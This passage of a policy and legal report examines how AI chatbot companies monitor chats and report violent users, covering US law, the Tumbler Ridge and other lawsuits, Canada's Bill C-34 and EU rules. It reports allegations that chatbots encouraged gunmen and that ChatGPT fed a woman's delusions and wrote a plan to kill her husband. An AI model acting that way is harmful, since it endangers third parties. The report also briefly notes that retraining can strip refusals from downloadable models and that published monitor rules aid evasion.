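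In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, argues that they can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. If the company's staff can't read a conversation, they can't see that the software misunderstood it unless the user agrees to share it. Each time the company updates its detector, someone has to check that the new version doesn't release more than the old one.

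Attestation also can't show that the program is good. A sealed monitor could look for protesters as easily as for bombers. Outsiders would have to inspect its instructions to rule this out, but publishing them would help attackers evade the monitor. Having a trusted auditor read the instructions in confidence is a reasonable compromise.

Auditors could also check who has been reading conversations. Anthropic's tamper-proof log for its strongest models would make this fairly easy, if auditors can see the reason for each access. Suppose one access in 1,000 is improper, such as an employee looking up a former partner. An auditor who checks 3,000 random accesses has about a 95% chance of finding at least one improper one. Checking whether reviewers dismissed real threats is harder, because the auditor would have to read the conversations, exposing them to another stranger.

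### Chatbots that the company can't see

A company could give up all access to its users' conversations. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the devices of the people talking hold the keys. A chatbot can't work quite the same way, because the model has to process the user's words. A provider can get close by running the model in sealed hardware that sends out nothing except the encrypted reply. Unlike OpenAI's system for businesses, a chatbot designed this way would return no safety signal, so the company couldn't flag a user or give the police any messages after an attack.

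The model could still refuse dangerous requests or urge the user to get help, but anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can weaken those protections by retraining it. These models also protect people with good reasons for privacy, such as a lawyer preparing a murder defence or a woman hiding from her husband. A ban on private chatbots would harm them and would be hard to enforce against copies people have already downloaded.

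It is harder to tell how many people choose such tools because of monitoring. After the 2025 court order, the software engineer Simon Willison predicted that paying API customers might well switch to providers whose retention policies the order didn't affect. Anthropic's retreat over its 30-day rule shows that businesses care enough to make a company change its terms. But businesses have contracts, regulators and lawyers, so their objections are weak evidence of what a teenager with a free account would do. OpenAI says that the Tumbler Ridge attacker talked about using other AI tools, but she was complaining about ChatGPT's cautious replies, not its monitoring.

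ChatGPT still had about 1.2 billion weekly users a year after OpenAI disclosed that it reports people to the police, so users did not leave in large numbers. That total can't show whether the most dangerous users left. If 600 of 1,200 people planning violence moved to a private model, ChatGPT's user count would fall by only 0.00005%, but OpenAI could no longer monitor half the people it was looking for.

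## What the law allows and requires

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right in their privacy policies to tell the police about a dangerous user. In the United States, they also need legal permission to hand over what the user wrote, because federal law protects stored messages. No general federal rule requires them to report a threat.

### The emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents, unless an exception applies. The most important exception here is for emergencies. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a company may give messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that someone is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the disclosure can't wait.

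The exception can apply even if the company turns out to be wrong or the user never named a victim. It fits the case of the Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. It is harder to apply to the invented user with a grievance against former colleagues, because a reviewer could find him worrying without believing there was an emergency. OpenAI's management took roughly that view of the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. If management sincerely saw no imminent danger, the exception might not have covered a referral, though OpenAI has explained its decision mainly by its own threshold rather than the Act. OpenAI can now refer users who never state a target or a time, so it will more often have to decide what counts as an emergency.

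The exception covers disclosure to the government but not to the person in danger, so OpenAI could not rely on it to send the former girlfriend the messages about her. A company could argue that users consented to such a warning when they accepted its privacy policy, but that is a weaker legal basis.

The Act gives a company less legal protection for sending chats directly to police in Canada or South Korea than for sending them to the FBI. It defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States, and its separate exception for foreign governments requires an order under an international agreement. Anthropic avoided this problem in the South Korean case by going through the FBI, though that may have taken longer.

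Companies have more freedom to disclose customer records when they are the target of a threat. The Act lets a provider do so when necessary to protect its own "rights or property", according to the text published by GPO (2010), the US government's publisher. This provision could cover a bomb threat against Anthropic's headquarters but not one against a school.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

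Congress wrote the Act for email and for businesses that rented time on remote computers. It covers services that let people send or receive electronic communications, and services that store or process data for the public. A message to a chatbot has no human recipient, so lawyers have had to ask whether it counts as a communication.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act clearly applies to conversations with a chatbot and protects both the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies. Someone who visits a website also exchanges data with a machine, and American courts have treated those exchanges as electronic communications for over 20 years. They have also treated the words people type into a search engine as the contents of communications.

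The US government has acted as if it agrees. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. But the FBI also got a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, which suggests that investigators normally seek one.

According to IT之家, OpenAI cited the Act in the Tumbler Ridge litigation as one of three reasons for keeping the attacker's chats sealed, along with privacy and the continuing police investigation. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that the argument based on the Act failed. Judge Corley also noted that neither the Canadian police nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked for secrecy.

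The main reason for doubt is a July 2024 ruling by a California appeal court that social media companies which keep access to users' content for their own business purposes fall outside the Act's ban on disclosure. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the ruling overturned decades of settled understanding. The court's reasoning would apply to most chatbots, since their makers scan conversations for misuse and often train on them. But a state court's reading of a federal law doesn't bind federal courts.

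Whether the Act covers chatbots matters little for an urgent referral, because the emergency exception permits the report even if it does. It matters much more in non-emergencies and in private lawsuits. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* concludes that the Act probably stops litigants from using a civil subpoena to get a person's chats from OpenAI, so they would have to ask the user instead.

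### What companies must report

Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, though it doesn't require them to search for it. Tim Marple said in a New York Times report reprinted by The Star that when he worked at OpenAI, its investigations team contacted law enforcement mainly about such material.

Federal law imposes no comparable duty for threats of violence. One justification is that a reviewer only has to recognise an abuse image, because the image itself is illegal. Writing about a shooting is usually legal, so the reviewer has to guess what the writer will do next.

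Some states have begun to regulate how chatbots respond to people in danger, but these efforts mostly concern suicide. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* describes a California law that requires a protocol for suicidal ideation and a New York proposal to keep chatbots out of discussions suited to licensed professionals. As the article describes them, neither measure would require a company to tell the police that a user wants to kill someone else.

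### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a company that reads its users' conversations for its own reasons, such as keeping its service safe, unless the company is acting as an agent of the government. To decide this, courts generally ask whether officials knew of and encouraged the search, and whether the company was pursuing its own purposes or mainly helping the police.

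A private company's search can count as a government search if the government encouraged it, even without ordering it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol in some cases and allowed them to in others. The court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. The court then upheld the tests as reasonable.

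Sean Zadig of Yahoo fears that a reporting law could turn chatbot companies' current investigations into unconstitutional searches. If Congress ordered companies to scan every chat for violent plans, and a report led police to a man with a rifle and a map of his old office, his lawyer could argue that the government had searched his conversations without a warrant. If the judge agreed, prosecutors might be unable to use the chats as evidence, or much of what the police found because of them. The police visit might still have saved lives, but convicting the man would be harder.

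Zadig's objection is much stronger against a duty to scan than against a duty to report. Courts have generally accepted evidence from the mandatory child abuse reports because companies choose whether to search. A law that required OpenAI to report only the threats its staff had already found would probably withstand the objection for the same reason. Heavy fines for missing a threat would weaken that defence, since a company would then have little choice about scanning.

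Human review also has a constitutional advantage. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had viewed them. If a company sent police a conversation that only its software had read, a defendant could make a similar argument.

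Police who want chats that a company hasn't volunteered face stricter rules. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, cites *United States v. Warshak* (2010), where an appeal court held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails. Prompts are content in the same sense. Lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought that users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats even though a company holds them.

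Pfefferkorn worries about warrants that start from a prompt instead of a suspect. For example, police could ask OpenAI to identify everyone who had asked about a certain building before an attack there. The list might include the attacker, but also cleaners, visitors and the invented user's former colleagues. Such demands can grow quickly. After Google began complying with warrants for location data on everyone near a crime scene, they came to make up more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

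### The therapist's duty to protect

Families suing AI companies often cite a rule about therapists. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes how Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors told the campus police that he should be confined. Officers found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

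In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Under California's current statute, a therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit a warning, and four that recognise no such duty.

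The doctors in the original case called the police, but Tarasoff was still killed. A chatbot company that followed California's current rule in full would also have to warn the victim, which the emergency exception to the Stored Communications Act doesn't clearly allow. Lawmakers who wanted to extend the therapist's duty to chatbots would probably need to change that exception too.

### How far the comparison holds

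American law doesn't usually make people responsible for stopping someone else's crime. Therapists are an exception because of their special relationship with their patients, and OpenAI denies having a similar relationship with its users. It told the court in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That argument is strong for the average user, but weaker when someone has confided violent thoughts for months and about a dozen OpenAI employees have discussed the messages.

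Reviewers' limited expertise also favours the companies. Lior notes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and the people who review flagged chats are usually not clinicians. But OpenAI says it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, so a court could hold it to a higher standard in those cases than in the thousands that an ordinary reviewer dismisses.

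Many threats that users make in chatbot conversations don't name a victim. The Florida case involved a particular former girlfriend, so a court could apply the therapist's rule almost unchanged. A user who fantasises about shooting strangers in a shopping centre endangers thousands of people, none of whom the company could identify. Some courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others have required a closer link to a particular victim. The invented user falls between these two cases because he never names his former colleagues, but they are a small group that police could find.

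The difference in scale may be the most serious. A therapist with 50 patients can think hard about each one. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users all counted as patients, even a very low error rate would produce many wrongful reports, and a company afraid of lawsuits would make more.

Lior argues that the duty is easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists because privacy norms are weaker online. This seems only partly right. Therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality that AI companies don't, but the Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, would also limit what those companies can disclose. Users who have read that ChatGPT conversations should be as private as therapy may also expect more privacy than Lior assumes.

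A later article, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026), proposes a narrow duty that would begin only after software had flagged a user and a person had reviewed the flag. The best argument for this duty is that the company would then have actual knowledge of the danger, and a court could ask the familiar question of whether it responded reasonably to what it knew. The duty would cover the first Tumbler Ridge account but not the second, because no employee is known to have read the second before the attack.

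The weakness of a duty based on knowledge is that a company could reduce its liability by employing fewer reviewers. Lior recognises that such a duty may reward ignorance, but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence. Courts could probably do so if a company shut down its monitoring completely, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had kept its review team too small on purpose.

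The wrongful death complaint against Google alleges that the company's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted it. If that is true, detection worked at least in part. But Lior's narrow duty would apply only if a person had reviewed the flags, and she doesn't report that anyone did.

### The lawsuits

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued later that month. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province bases its case on its claim that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

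| Attack or death | Main claims | Company's response | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Negligence; aiding and abetting the attacker | No duty to warn; the cases belong in Canada; plaintiffs quote the chats selectively | Request to dismiss pending in December |
| Florida State University | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan | It could not have known his plans; no duty to warn; free speech | Plaintiff opposing the defence in October |
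| Alleged murder plot in North Carolina | ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions and wrote a plan to kill her husband | None reported | Lawsuit reported in November |
| Jonathan Gavalas | Defective design; negligence | Google says its safeguards generally work well | Filed in March |

The plaintiffs make two kinds of claim. The first is that a company knew about a dangerous user and told nobody, which depends on a duty to warn. The second is that the chatbot itself contributed to the violence, which a plaintiff can argue without any duty to warn. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a North Carolina lawsuit that makes the second kind of claim. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman that her husband was abusive, then gave her a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment. A court could hold OpenAI liable for those replies even if no employee could have known about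 them.

OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A judge deciding such a motion generally assumes that the facts alleged are true. OpenAI's count of more than 1,800 refusals should therefore matter less at this stage than whether the law imposes any duty. If Corley agrees that the cases belong in British Columbia, her court may never decide whether there is a duty.

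Aiding and abetting is probably harder to prove than negligence, because it usually requires showing that the company knowingly helped. The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI's failures contributed to the deaths. For the failure to warn, that depends on what Canadian police would have done with a report in 2025.

In the Florida State case, OpenAI also invokes the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the shooting told the court that the amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. Several AI companies have used this defence in cases about violent deaths, according to Noema's *When The AI Says To Kill*. The defence has some force against complaints about general information that any book could contain. It is less convincing for instructions tailored to one person's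 crime, and it has little force against a complaint that staff read a user's threats and didn't report them.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. Steel and colleagues call it the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on AI chatbots. The bill has a separate division for chatbots, though most of the public debate has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

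Section 51, in the text published by the Parliament of Canada, requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must then direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Operators must also reduce the risk that their chatbots will encourage such acts.

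Canada's Bill C-34 would not require a company to report a user to the police. The company would have to submit a digital safety plan describing the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify them. The plan would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. A company with no referral policy could apparently comply by saying so. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

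These plans would fill only some of the gaps in the companies' published figures. The bill expressly requires a count of police notifications, but not of accounts that software flagged for violence, accounts that staff reviewed, or bans. It also requires information on staffing, which could reveal whether a company has enough reviewers. The public version must omit the circumstances of each notification. A company may also leave out trade secrets, and it might argue that its referral criteria qualify.

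Researchers would face a similar obstacle. The Commission could order companies to give accredited researchers access to data, but the companies would have to withhold the circumstances in which they notified police. Withholding this information makes sense during an investigation, but it would also prevent outsiders from comparing what a company told the police with what officers later found, which is the best way to judge the quality of the referrals.

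Section 51 is hard to reconcile with the government's statement that the bill would not require services to monitor proactively for all harmful content. A chatbot can't interrupt someone who expresses violent intent unless software checks what every user writes. The chatbot itself could do this without creating a record or alerting an employee, but the check would still apply to everyone. It would probably miss the invented user, because he never says he intends to hurt anyone.

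Neilson, in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, fears that companies will put protecting themselves ahead of their users' interests, and that Canadians will have to assume someone is monitoring their chats. Neilson is vice president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against the bill. Overreaction is a reasonable concern because the penalties are large. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the regulator could impose penalties of up to 10 million dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines for the most serious offences could reach 20 million dollars or 5%. A company could respond by interrupting every angry joke. Techdirt expects California's law to have this effect on conversations about suicide, with chatbots repeating crisis numbers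 or cutting people off. But interrupting too many chats doesn't oblige a company to call the police more often, so the bill more clearly pushes companies to interrupt chats than to report users.

The bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. Its chatbot duties would take effect much later because many details depend on regulations. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member who said the government estimates that setting up the regulator and writing its first rules would take 12 to 18 months or more.

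### Europe's duty to report suspicions

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen, and the service must hand over the relevant information it has.

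The Digital Services Act's rules for hosting services apply to ChatGPT only if it counts as one, meaning a service that stores information supplied by users at their request. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the text doesn't mention chatbots. ChatGPT does store what users type and upload, often for years, which is a good argument for including it. But most people use a chatbot to get an answer, not to store their question, and the model writes much of what the service keeps. The fact that chats are private wouldn't be enough to exclude chatbots, since hosting services include private cloud storage.

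If Article 18 does apply, it requires companies to report more than OpenAI's own policy does. A company must report a suspicion that a life-threatening crime is likely, even if the crime is not imminent. A company whose employees had debated calling the police about a European user, as OpenAI's did about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, would struggle to argue that it had no such suspicion.

*How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) introduces its argument for European action with the Finnish case in Pirkkala. Article 18 would not necessarily have helped there, because a service has to be aware of information before it has to report it. It isn't clear that an unread software flag counts as awareness, and the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. Article 18 has the same weakness as Lior's proposal, because a company that reads less will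 have less to report.

| | Must a company report threats? | Must it search for them? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal duty; it may report emergencies | No |
| Canada, under Bill C-34 | No, but it must disclose its criteria, if it has any | No general duty, but chatbots must react to stated violent intent |
| European Union | Yes, for hosting services that suspect a life-threatening crime | No |

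### Who should decide when to call the police

Marple wants American lawmakers to require AI companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. He argues that the police, not company employees, should decide whether a threat is credible. Police can check for guns, earlier complaints and a frightened former partner, while a company mostly has the chats. A company also has a reason to stay silent, because a report may reveal that its chatbot gave a dangerous user useful advice, and a legal duty to report would remove that choice.

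The difficulty is the number of reports. In the earlier example of a service with 1.2 billion users, two good detectors flagged about 13,000 people a week. If the company reported them all, police would receive about 670,000 reports a year from that company alone, more than nine in ten of them about harmless people. Mike German, the former FBI agent, warned that police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". A duty limited to threats that staff had found credible would produce far fewer reports, but the company would again be deciding whom to report.

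Letting companies decide has advantages. They can change a threshold within days of discovering a mistake, while a legislature may take years. They can also end a chat or suggest a helpline where a law might require a report. Voluntary searches are also less likely to raise constitutional problems. But OpenAI had this discretion in June 2025, and outsiders learned about its decision only after eight people had died. They still can't compare that decision with similar ones about other users.

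The NYU Center on Tech Policy's framework is meant to let companies use their own judgement while holding them accountable for how they use it. It would legally require a chatbot company to maintain, publish and follow a policy on violent threats. Its narrow standard for referrals would leave the company discretion over worrying conversations that aren't clearly illegal. The framework includes privacy protections and doesn't impose a general duty to monitor. Its best feature is that a regulator could check whether a company had followed its own procedure without having to decide, after an attack, whether a reviewer should have predicted it.

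This goes further than Bill C-34, which doesn't require companies to have a referral policy. It might still have made no difference at Tumbler Ridge. In June 2025, OpenAI had a threshold for referral, people reviewed the account, and management decided that the account didn't meet it. The company could therefore have followed a published policy and still told nobody.

The value of such a law would therefore depend on what the policy had to contain. Lawmakers could set a deadline for opening serious flags, name the kind of official who must make the final decision, and require independent review of threats against the company itself. They could also require a second review whenever management overrules investigators who want to call the police. OpenAI disputes parts of the plaintiffs' account of June 2025, but that rule would at least have left a written record of who decided and why.
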